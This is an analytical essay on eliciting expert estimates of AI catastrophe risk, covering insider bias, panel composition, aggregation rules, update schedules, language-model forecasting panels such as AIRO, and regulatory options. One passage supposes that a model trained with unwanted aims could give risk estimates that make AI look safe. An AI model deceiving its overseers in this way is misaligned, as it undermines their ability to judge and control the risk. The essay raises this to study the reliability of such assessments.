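Experts who work for developers can have reasons to overstate the danger as well as to play it down. Under the EU Code, a company forecasts when its models will pass the next risk tier. A late date gives the company grounds to postpone the safeguards it would need by then, but it may want to give investors and recruits an earlier date to make its technology look impressive.

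AI company leaders tend to give early dates in public for human-level or superhuman AI. Murphy and colleagues contrast their predictions of 2026–2029 with the much slower progress that LEAP's median expert expected. Marketing may explain the gap, but the leaders also see more of the evidence, and people who expect slow progress are less likely to start an AI company, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone is exaggerating.

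An employee who owns $2 million of shares would lose $200,000 if a high risk estimate delayed a release and lowered the share price by 10%. Lying as one of ten anonymous panelists would still be a poor way to protect that money, because one answer rarely changes the result much. The employee is more likely to have a motivational bias they don't notice, and asking them to be honest doesn't correct that.

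Working in the field doesn't guarantee a low estimate of risk, though. In AI Impacts' survey of published AI researchers, whose careers generally benefit from enthusiasm about AI, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Outsiders have interests too. An advocacy group can raise money more easily if the danger looks large. A safety organisation whose funders want to reduce AI risk might lose its grants if it concluded that the risk was negligible. Outside evaluators hired by developers want the next contract and continued access to models, which gives them a reason to avoid alarming results. An academic may need a developer's computing credits, or hope to work there.

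Choosing experts from outside the companies does not by itself remove bias. Q16 PBC, which is recruiting volunteers for a quarterly assessment of AI capabilities, reasonably argues that such assessments shouldn't rely on the chief executives of AI labs because of their conflict of interest. But it advertised for panellists on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already consider AI an urgent danger, so its volunteers may not be a neutral sample even if they own no shares in AI labs.

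Even a neutral-sounding requirement for choosing experts can shift their risk estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may have convinced the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it. Either way, a panel limited to people who know the safety literature will probably give higher estimates than one open to all AI researchers.

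### Who agrees to take part

LEAP's organisers published how many people they listed as potential participants in each group and how many took part:

| Group | People on the list | Took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Policy specialists were about three times as likely to take part as people from industry. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as everyone else. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, making them about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without such ties. Murphy and colleagues define these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

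The organisers corrected for both imbalances by giving more weight to lab staff and less to people with ties to effective altruism, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the imbalances among respondents had little effect, but the correction assumes that lab staff who declined would have answered like those who took part. If some declined because of confidentiality agreements, the missing people may be the ones who know most about unreleased models, and reweighting the other answers cannot replace theirs.

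The MIT Delphi study had even fewer insiders. Of the 227 experts who stated their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The smallest group of specialists who rated a risk's severity had 34 members, and would have included one or two of the nine if they were spread evenly.

Saeri and colleagues also asked who should address each risk, and the panel assigned the highest responsibility for nearly all of them to developers of general-purpose AI. The panel may well be right, but it included very few of the developers' own staff, who might have disagreed.

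A low response rate makes these problems worse. In *FAQ*, Grace defends AI Impacts' survey by comparing it with another survey of AI researchers that had a response rate of only 4%. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about AI, and 6% of the worried and 2% of the others reply. The overall response rate is then 4%, and three-quarters of the replies come from worried people.

### How much the groups differ

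Affiliation seems to make little difference to views on AI progress and its economic effects. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. But LEAP's list of participants includes only 57 people from industry, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

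Estimates of catastrophe vary more between groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out more than a decade earlier. They asked people how likely human-level machine intelligence, assuming it will exist, would be to cause an existential catastrophe. The estimate was 24% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among highly cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. An organiser could have tripled the estimate by recruiting at a conference instead of from a list of citations, even without choosing anyone for their employer.

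Which group is more alarmed depends on the question. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophe than specialists did. But in LEAP, superforecasters gave a smaller AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050) a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The most important comparison, between developers' staff and other experts, is missing. Saeri and colleagues reported their experts' answers only in aggregate, and the institute's summary of its risk survey does not separate the two groups. No published study appears to compare employees who own shares with colleagues who don't, or evaluators under contract to developers with those who have no such contract. Insider bias is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it for estimates of catastrophe. Organisers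 who already record affiliations could start to fill this gap with little extra work by publishing separate catastrophe estimates for each type of employer, as long as each group is large enough to hide individual answers.

### How the aggregation rule decides who matters

If six outside experts estimate a 1% chance that a new model will contribute to some disaster, and four insiders estimate 0.1%, the median is 1%, the same as it would be without the insiders. The arithmetic mean is 0.64%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.40%.

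If the company's risk limit is 0.5%, it would hold the model back under the median or the mean but release it under the geometric mean of odds. An organiser who chooses how to combine the answers after seeing them can therefore determine whether the model is released.

The composition of the panel matters just as much:

| Panel | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
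| Ten outsiders | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Six outsiders, four insiders | 1% | 0.64% | 0.40% |
| Five outsiders, five insiders | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| Four outsiders, six insiders | 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.25% |

Replacing two outsiders with insiders cuts the median estimate from 1% to 0.1%, even though no expert has changed their estimate. The mean falls much less, from 0.64% to 0.46%. An organiser should therefore decide who sits on the panel and how to combine the estimates before anyone gives one.

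No rule can determine from the ten estimates alone whether the insiders deserve more weight. They may say 0.1% because they have seen the model fail at the dangerous task in a test, or because they don't want to believe that their work could do harm.

### Exclusion and its exceptions

The simplest remedy is to exclude anyone with a financial interest, and US rules for scientific advisers come close to this but allow exceptions. A federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars advisers who serve as government employees, even part-time ones, from working on specific matters that affect their own finances. An official can waive the bar by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Under a similar rule, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, should not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict unless it is unavoidable and they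 disclose it publicly.

These exceptions would suit AI panels, but organisers could easily abuse them. Since developers' staff know things nobody else does, an organiser could call almost any conflict unavoidable. A stricter version would require the organiser to write down what the person knows, why the panel needs it, and why no one without a conflict could supply it. A former employee who has sold their shares might be able to supply it instead, although their knowledge would soon be out of date.

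Excluding experts with conflicts of interest deprives the panel of evidence, and the organiser must also decide which interests count as conflicts. In 2017, the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but not those who worked for the companies it regulated. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020. An AI rule that excluded developers' shareholders but not their contractors, or safety organisations but not industry associations, could bias a panel in the same way while appearing to protect its independence.

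Strong opinions and financial interests need different remedies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise US agencies to have a fair balance of viewpoints, so a committee can include a strong critic of AI companies if it also includes people who disagree. Balancing financial interests makes less sense. Someone who would profit from a low estimate and someone who would profit from a high one might cancel each other out in the average, but neither would help the panel find the right answer.

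### Disclosure, separate results and anonymity

Panellists can easily disclose their employer, shares, contracts, grants, public positions and any agreement that limits what they can say. But a reader who learns that four of ten experts own shares in the developer would still have to guess how far to adjust the estimate.

Publishing results by group makes disclosure more useful. In the example, readers would see 1% for outsiders and 0.1% for insiders instead of a single figure of 0.64%, and could ask what explains the tenfold gap. However, small groups produce unstable figures and make individual panellists easier to identify. Panellists may also start to answer as representatives of their side, especially if they know journalists will compare the groups.

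Anonymity protects an employee who thinks the company's new model is dangerous and fears the consequences of saying so. It does much less to address financial interests, because an employee who owns shares in the company still has a stake in its success when answering anonymously. Saeri and colleagues say that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limited how much individual interests could influence their results. Anonymity may have removed pressure from employers, but reporting only aggregates prevents readers from checking whether people with different interests gave different answers.

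An organiser can get most of the benefit by knowing the experts' names but publishing only each one's type of employer, reasons and estimate. The organiser can then ask follow-up questions and check old forecasts. Withholding the names protects insiders far better on a panel with 20 of them than on one with two, and it works badly when only a handful of companies take part, as in the AI Office's plan to pool developers' forecasts.

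### Insiders as witnesses

An organiser can also ask insiders for evidence but not for probabilities. Many advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration work partly like this, with an industry representative who joins the discussion but has no vote. The role also resembles that of a proponent in the seismic studies, who argues for a model while others evaluate it.

On an AI panel, a developer's employee might report that the new model completed three of ten simulated cyberattacks, and explain how much help it had and which safeguards were switched off. Outsiders would judge what these results mean for real attacks. This makes good use of the employee's knowledge, because it is easier to verify whether a test happened than whether a probability estimate is honest.

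Its weakness is that the witness chooses what to mention. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers highlight positive examples and leave out failures. The panel can reduce this by writing the questions itself. It could ask for every test of a capability in the past six months, including abandoned ones, and require a named executive to confirm that the list is complete.

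The panel also loses judgments that are hard to put into a document. A researcher who has worked with a model for a year may have a good sense of whether a week's work would fix a failure, even if no test shows it. The organiser could record such a judgment as a probability, publish it next to the panel's result, and leave it out of the combined figure.

### Giving outsiders the same evidence

If outsiders could read the confidential evidence, the panel would depend less on insiders. Workshop participants supported giving the public the main findings and trusted technical bodies the detailed scenarios and numbers as well. A panellist with security clearance could, for example, read how a model helped with part of a biological attack without the organiser publishing instructions.

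Developers may refuse to disclose risks if doing so could lead to lawsuits, so participants also suggested legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for a neutral body that collects information companies hesitate to give directly to a regulator. Such protection could shield a developer that knew about a danger and did little about it, so it would have to cover the reporting but not a failure to respond.

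Confidential access can make outside experts dependent on the developer. Those who sign a secrecy agreement may be unable to publish their reasons, and those who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. Jackson and colleagues report a warning that no organisation should audit a developer after providing services to it, and they list random assignment of evaluators as a possible safeguard. If developers paid into a common fund and a third party chose evaluators at random, a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract, but the evaluator chosen might know less about the risk.

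Shared access would also help explain why insiders and outsiders disagree. The organiser could ask the six outsiders for an estimate before and after they read the confidential file. If their median fell from 1% to 0.2%, most of the gap with the insiders' 0.1% would probably come from evidence the outsiders had lacked. If it stayed at 1%, the gap would have to come from something else, such as the insiders' interests or experience that a file can't convey. The test works only if the file is complete, since a developer could also lower the outsiders' estimates by leaving out the worst results.

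### Different seats for different questions

The case for including insiders is strongest for forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Insiders know what their company is training, and the capability will often arrive soon enough to score their forecasts. A panel could therefore let them give probabilities, publish these separately from the outsiders', and learn over several rounds whether their inside knowledge outweighs their bias. If insiders repeatedly predict dates that are too late, the next panel can correct for it.

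Who should estimate a parameter in a risk model depends on who holds the evidence. Developers may have the best records of how often their safeguards block requests for help with an attack, so their staff should at least testify on that. They have no comparable advantage in estimating how many groups want to carry out a biological attack, and there is little reason to accept their conflicts of interest on that question.

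Insiders know only part of what determines the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on attackers, governments and other companies. Nobody can check the estimate against outcomes in time to discover a bias. An organiser should therefore have outsiders who have read the confidential evidence produce the main estimate, and hear insiders as witnesses. If insiders also want to give a probability, the organiser can publish it labelled with their type of employer. A reader who sees 0.1% from insiders beside 1% from outsiders can then ask for the test results behind the insiders' figure.

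## Can formal elicitation keep pace with AI?

A developer may have a newer model by the time a panel has heard from the developer's staff and read the confidential file. A typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Some nuclear studies have taken years. The MIT Delphi study ran its rounds in late 2025 and came out in June 2026, IDM reported, so its answers were about half a year old by then.

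### How far the evidence moves in a year

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a working week.

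If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months:

| Time since the experts received their evidence | Doubling every 131 days | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 6.9 | 8 | 10.1 |

If a panel begins a twelve-month study with evidence about week-long tasks, models could therefore be completing tasks that take seven to ten weeks by the time it finishes. Test scores can rise even faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like score for the best model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. A panel that began a twelve-month study with the March score would have had outdated evidence by the halfway point.

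A test that models have nearly mastered also stops being useful as evidence, so the analyst needs a new one for the next round. Replacing tests is getting more difficult, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

AI's ability to do work inside AI companies seems to be growing more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark at the same success rate gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is partly because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also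 messier than those a computer can mark. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

Even so, a year-long study would miss a lot of progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The eightfold growth in the table is a reasonable guide to how quickly evidence about well-defined, checkable tasks goes out of date. It probably overstates the change in how much AI helps with real work, which is usually more relevant to a risk model.

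### Estimates that age and estimates that last

Not every answer in a study goes out of date at the same speed:

| Quantity | What makes it out of date | How to keep it current |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the best model can do | Each new model | Test the model |
| When a capability will arrive | New models and changed training plans | Ask experts every few months |
| How often an attack works, given AI of a stated ability | New defences, or evidence that the test is a poor guide to real attacks | Ask again when such evidence appears |
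| How often a novice's cell culture fails without AI | Slow changes in laboratory practice | Ask again after several years |

Analysts can keep a study useful for longer by asking for estimates at several levels of AI ability. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of some attack at 0.2% if AI cannot plan it unaided and at 1% if it can, and they think there is a 25% chance that AI has the ability. The overall estimate is 0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 1%, or 0.4%. If a new model then demonstrates the ability, the analyst can replace 25% with 100% and immediately update the estimate to 1%, without consulting the experts again. Jackson and colleagues describe how a Bayesian network can do this for a whole risk model as benchmark results and incident reports come in.

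Such estimates still need checking. The first biology panel's higher figure depended on a link between the virology test and the risk that the second panel apparently did not accept. An analyst who had switched to that figure once AI passed the test would have been relying on that link.

### Repeats, triggers and expiry dates

A standing panel saves organisers the time it takes to recruit experts, train them and check for conflicts of interest. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its questions about catastrophe in the ninth wave of LEAP, so it already had the experts. Keeping the same people also makes changes easier to interpret. If a new panel says 3% where an old one said 2%, the organiser may just have invited people who were already more worried. But members of a standing panel may stick to their earlier answers to appear consistent, and some will leave. The organiser should therefore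 recruit a few replacements each year and report their answers separately at first.

Repeating elicitation on a fixed schedule prevents anyone from choosing a convenient moment to ask. If task lengths double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual rounds, 2.8-fold between half-yearly rounds and 1.7-fold between quarterly rounds. Repeating only the questions that go out of date quickly would keep the workload manageable.

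A scheduled update can still come months after an important event, so an organiser could also name triggers for an earlier update, such as a serious incident, the result of an uplift trial or a model that scores above every level the experts considered. The trigger should be a measured result rather than a new version number, because a developer could call a large improvement a minor version.

It also matters whether estimates of AI progress include unreleased models. From August to October 2026, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace, higher than the 1.7 times in a recent Anthropic system card, because METR included models that the company had not released. About six weeks before METR's report, another system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times,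 according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A trigger tied to public releases would have come too late to detect this change.

Experts who update their estimates straight after a vivid incident can overestimate the risk of similar ones. The organiser could collect a quick estimate within days for urgent decisions, then ask the same questions a month later, when the facts are clearer. If the later estimates are usually much lower, the next quick estimate deserves less weight.

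Estimates can be given an expiry date in case nobody updates them. It might read "valid until 31 March 2027, or until a model completes half of the tasks in this test". The date can be based on how much AI would have to improve before the experts changed their answer. If they say their answer would hold until the length of tasks that models can complete doubles, the estimate should last about four months at the current rate. The rule also has to specify what happens when an estimate expires. If a developer can keep citing it, the expiry date has little effect, but if the developer must halt a deployment, everyone involved will be under pressure to renew the old number without much thought.

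RAND, a research organisation, is building a system that combines automatic monitoring with expert judgment. An earlier one-off assessment, which RAND helped carry out, rated 57 AI tools for biology and placed 13 in the category of highest concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated successor. Software will eventually find and screen new tools so that experts can review the ones that matter most. This uses experts' time well, provided they also review a random sample of the tools the software rejects.

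### A panel made of language models

In Scalable Delphi, Lorenz and Fritz tested a more radical way to save time, replacing the human panel with a language model. SaferAI had already used language models as experts in most of its risk models, but Lorenz and Fritz tested the approach much more thoroughly. They gave one model five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and ran a Delphi exercise among them with the same model as mediator.

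Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attack succeeds, so the researchers tested the personas' first-round answers on known benchmark scores. They took AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores.

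This result is good, but the task was easier than real risk assessment. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI models are strong, which is little help in estimating how well a hospital's defences would hold up. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and such agents matter most in frontier AI assessment. The ranges the panellists gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

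The researchers then used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In SaferAI's pilot on hacking puzzles, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by five percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either. In the larger ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the numbers of attackers and attempts, where the human experts had also disagreed most.

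The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, while the human experts gave 120 mm. Nobody knows yet which is closer. When the researchers added observations made after the human study to the evidence and reran the GPT-5.1 panel, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Updating the human estimates in the same way would have meant reconvening specialists years later.

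A mistake in the ransomware study shows both an advantage and a risk of this method. The instructions gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the question was about the size of a payment. Four of the five personas in each panel instead started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The answers looked odd because they fell below the baseline for attackers without AI. After the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level. The researchers could find and fix the problem with little effort, but eight of the ten personas, across two different models, had made the same mistake. If that mistake had led to plausible answers, the agreement between the panels would have seemed to confirm them.

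The personas add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models with the same persona. After the mediator's summary, those differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Adding more personas to one model is therefore a poor way to get more opinions. If the errors of *n* panellists have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.9, five panellists are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between underlying models, because the final spread is too narrow.

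### AIRO's weekly forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly catastrophe forecasts by language models. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. For the launch in September, the institute chose GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 based on their scores on a general index of AI capability. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

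The questions cover pandemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI as well as events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Horizons run from six months to 2100. On the largest events, the models gave higher estimates than LEAP's experts had given a few months earlier on similar questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported:

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
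| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. This fivefold spread is small compared with the gaps between human forecasters, but it does not mean the models are more accurate. They were trained on much of the same text, and they can find LEAP's published results when they search the web. LEAP's experts can now consult AIRO too, so later agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

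AIRO also asks the models to forecast the top score on the capability index six months ahead, and then to estimate the risk if the score is higher than expected. In September, the models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile. With such conditional estimates, a regulator would have a new risk estimate as soon as the real score arrived. But current AI models may not be good at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the institute about a year earlier in which AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game that researchers can replay with one change, so that they can compare the forecast effect of the change with its actual effect.

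Weekly updates also create a false sense of movement. Suppose the models' estimates for 2050 are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, which gives AIRO's median of 6%. If a new model with an estimate of 7.5% replaces the one at 1.5%, the median rises to 7.25% even though nothing in the world has changed. The institute could prevent confusion by running the old and new sets of models on the same day and publishing both medians.

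### Can AI models judge the risk from AI?

The argument for trusting AIRO rests largely on AI models' record on other questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute cautioned that it was extrapolating from superforecasters' answers last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated, and that many questions rewarded looking up data. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

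It also raises the possibility that AI systems copy prediction markets. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants and found that none clearly beat the market price, and neither did the superforecasters' median. Matching the market is still useful where a market exists, but there is no market price worth copying for the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. Success on the benchmark therefore does not show that the models can estimate that probability.

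Forecasts of AI progress are particularly weak. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which the blog counts as another miss. Asking a model to assume fast progress apparently doesn't help, because the model raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what fast progress would lead to.

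The judgment needed to assess the risk of catastrophe also differs from the tasks on which models have improved most. METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the dispute over catastrophe is partly about such arguments.

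Using AI models to estimate AI risk is also circular. All four models at AIRO's launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide how their models are trained to discuss AI risk. That training could push the estimates up or down even if neither company intended it. If training had also given a model aims that its developers did not want, the model might give estimates that make AI look safe. The assessment would then be least reliable in the case it is meant to detect. Using models from several developers reduces the influence of any one company's training, but the models may all have unwanted aims.

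Some of this can be tested on smaller events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that AIRO also covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which are observable and may be informative about larger risks. Progress will be slower than the weekly schedule implies because the forecast periods overlap. If the models forecast every week for a year whether a loss will occur within the next six months, the 52 forecasts together cover only 18 months, or three separate half-years.

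Simulated panels are already good enough for some jobs. An analyst can use one to find ambiguous questions before experts see them, or to learn which piece of evidence changes the answer most. A simulated panel could also show when to consult human experts again. For example, human experts might put a risk at 4% and a simulated panel might put it at 8%. If the simulated estimate rises to 12% after a new model's test results, that increase of half is a good reason to go back to the human experts, but not to adopt the 12% or even raise the human figure to 6%. To avoid false alarms, the analyst would first run the simulated panel several times on unchanged evidence to see how much its answers vary. The institute itself offers automated forecasting as a "supplement to human elicitation", and the evidence supports little beyond that.

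### Would guidance slow assessments down?

Guidance would cause delay if it required the full procedure for every number. A risk model like SaferAI's needs dozens of estimates, and many of them barely affect the result. EFSA allows lighter versions of the procedure, and that approach would suit AI. A full panel would estimate the few quantities that could change a decision, and one or two people would make and document a judgment for each of the rest.

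For those few quantities, guidance could save time. Suppose an agency starting from nothing spends four weeks wording its questions, six finding experts and checking them for conflicts of interest, three compiling evidence, four collecting estimates and three on analysis and review. Task lengths would more than double in those 20 weeks. With tested question templates, a standing panel and an evidence file that staff keep current, the agency might need one week for wording, one for evidence, three for estimates and two for analysis and review. Task lengths would grow by about a third in those seven weeks. These durations are illustrative, and the saving depends on someone paying for the panel and the staff between studies. Jackson and colleagues likewise conclude that progress depends on institutions able to maintain risk models over time.

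Agreeing on access beforehand could also help. Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust. Setting a rule in advance for what reviewers may publish would avoid arguments about publication during an urgent assessment, though it would not by itself make a company more open.

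The guidance can also go out of date. EPA's white paper took more than six years, and a document written that slowly about AI would name tests that had become too easy for models long before it was published. The parts that change least, such as asking experts for private first estimates and recording their reasons, could go in the main text. Named tests, capability levels and triggers could go in an annex that staff revise every few months.

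An agency will sometimes have to decide within days. In those cases, guidance should require at least a written question, separate answers from a few experts, and their reasons. This emergency version could become the normal one because it takes less work. One safeguard would be to let such an estimate expire after 60 days unless a full panel has confirmed or replaced it.

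## Who could issue guidance, and how binding should it be?

A rule that emergency estimates expire after 60 days needs an organization with the authority to write it and the staff to notice when a company ignores it. The candidates include the EU's AI Office, government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, standards bodies and the developers themselves. Which is suitable depends on how much the guidance requires.

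### Five options

Without common guidance, each developer chooses its own method and decides how much to disclose, which the EU Code largely allows now. A reporting standard would require disclosure but leave the choice of method to developers. An advisory handbook would require neither disclosure nor a particular method. Under graduated requirements, developers would do more work on estimates that matter more, as in the four levels of seismic study. Under a mandatory protocol, an independent panel would make the important estimates, and the developer could not substitute its own.

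| Option | Comparability | Cost | Speed | Resistance to manipulation | Risk of giving weak numbers authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No common guidance | Poor | Lowest | Fastest | Poor | Low |
| Reporting standard | Fair: readers can see how methods differ | Low | Fast | Fair: readers can see some questionable choices | Low to moderate |
| Advisory handbook | Good only among those who follow it | Low to moderate | Depends on the method chosen | Poor | Moderate |
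| Graduated requirements | Good for the most important estimates | Moderate | Fast for minor estimates | Good if the developer doesn't decide what is important | Moderate |
| Mandatory panel | Good | High | Slow | Good against developers, weaker against whoever appoints the panel | High |

These ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried all five options on the same AI question. The easiest difference to illustrate is the time each option takes. Suppose a developer's risk assessment contains 40 estimates, and recording each one takes an hour. A reporting standard then takes 40 hours of staff time. If 12 experts each spend two hours on every estimate, a mandatory panel takes 960 hours of expert time, excluding the organisers' time. If the panel covers only the three estimates that could change the release decision, and staff record the other 37, the total is 109 hours.

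A developer could avoid the panel by calling every estimate unimportant, so graduated requirements need a test of importance. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling thought sensitivity analysis was promising. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input to see how much the result changes. Suppose the overall risk is 0.1% and the developer's limit is 0.5%. If the highest plausible number of attackers would raise the risk to 1%, the developer needs a panel to estimate that number. An input that could at most double the risk, to 0.2%, doesn't require a panel by itself. But three such inputs could together raise the risk to 0.8%, so the analyst also has to vary them jointly. The regulator should set the highest plausible values, because a developer could otherwise pass the test by choosing narrow ranges.

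A reporting standard has a different loophole. A developer could consult three panels, get medians of 0.2%, 0.6% and 1%, and fully document only the first. Medical journals faced a similar problem with clinical trials and began requiring researchers to register them before enrolling patients. An AI regulator could require developers to register each elicitation before it begins and to list all of them in the final record.

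An advisory handbook mainly helps people who already want to do the job well. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar tool, a workbook that guides developers, evaluators and regulators through an assessment and in which they document their evidence and assumptions. But a developer that prefers a vague answer can choose not to use it.

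A mandatory panel gives developers the least influence, but its figures would carry the most official weight, whether or not that weight is justified. Many AI risk models may produce only a lower bound, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could happen. If the scenarios they model account for half the risk and add up to 0.3%, the full risk is 0.6%. A regulator with a limit of 0.5% would then approve the release based on an official figure that left out half the risk. Workshop participants therefore thought a lower bound may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to fund first, but that a safety limit calls for an upper bound.

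### The case against writing rules now

Nobody yet knows which method should be the standard. Specialists disagree about whether to represent a risk as a fault tree, an event tree or a Bayesian network, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such choices are hard to revisit. If a regulator required one of these in 2027, developers would buy software for it, train staff and collect the data it needs. If researchers then found a better method in 2029, every developer would have a reason to oppose switching, and the new estimates wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

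A uniform method could also hide errors. Workshop participants were converging on the view that the field will need several risk models. Analysts can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree, and can learn which assumptions matter when they disagree. If every developer had to use the same official model, they would all repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would be little evidence that their results were correct.

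Rules might slow the search for better evidence. Jackson and colleagues think expert elicitation is increasingly used partly to compensate for tests that don't resemble real attacks. Once a regulator accepts an expert's estimate, a developer has less reason to pay for an experiment that could replace it.

These are good arguments against requiring a particular method, but they are much weaker against requiring disclosure, which is possible with any type of risk model. Disclosed records would also help researchers find out which methods work. Without them, a regulator who waits until 2029 may know little more than today. Waiting could also make developers' current habits the standard by default, since the Code defines best practice by what developers accept.

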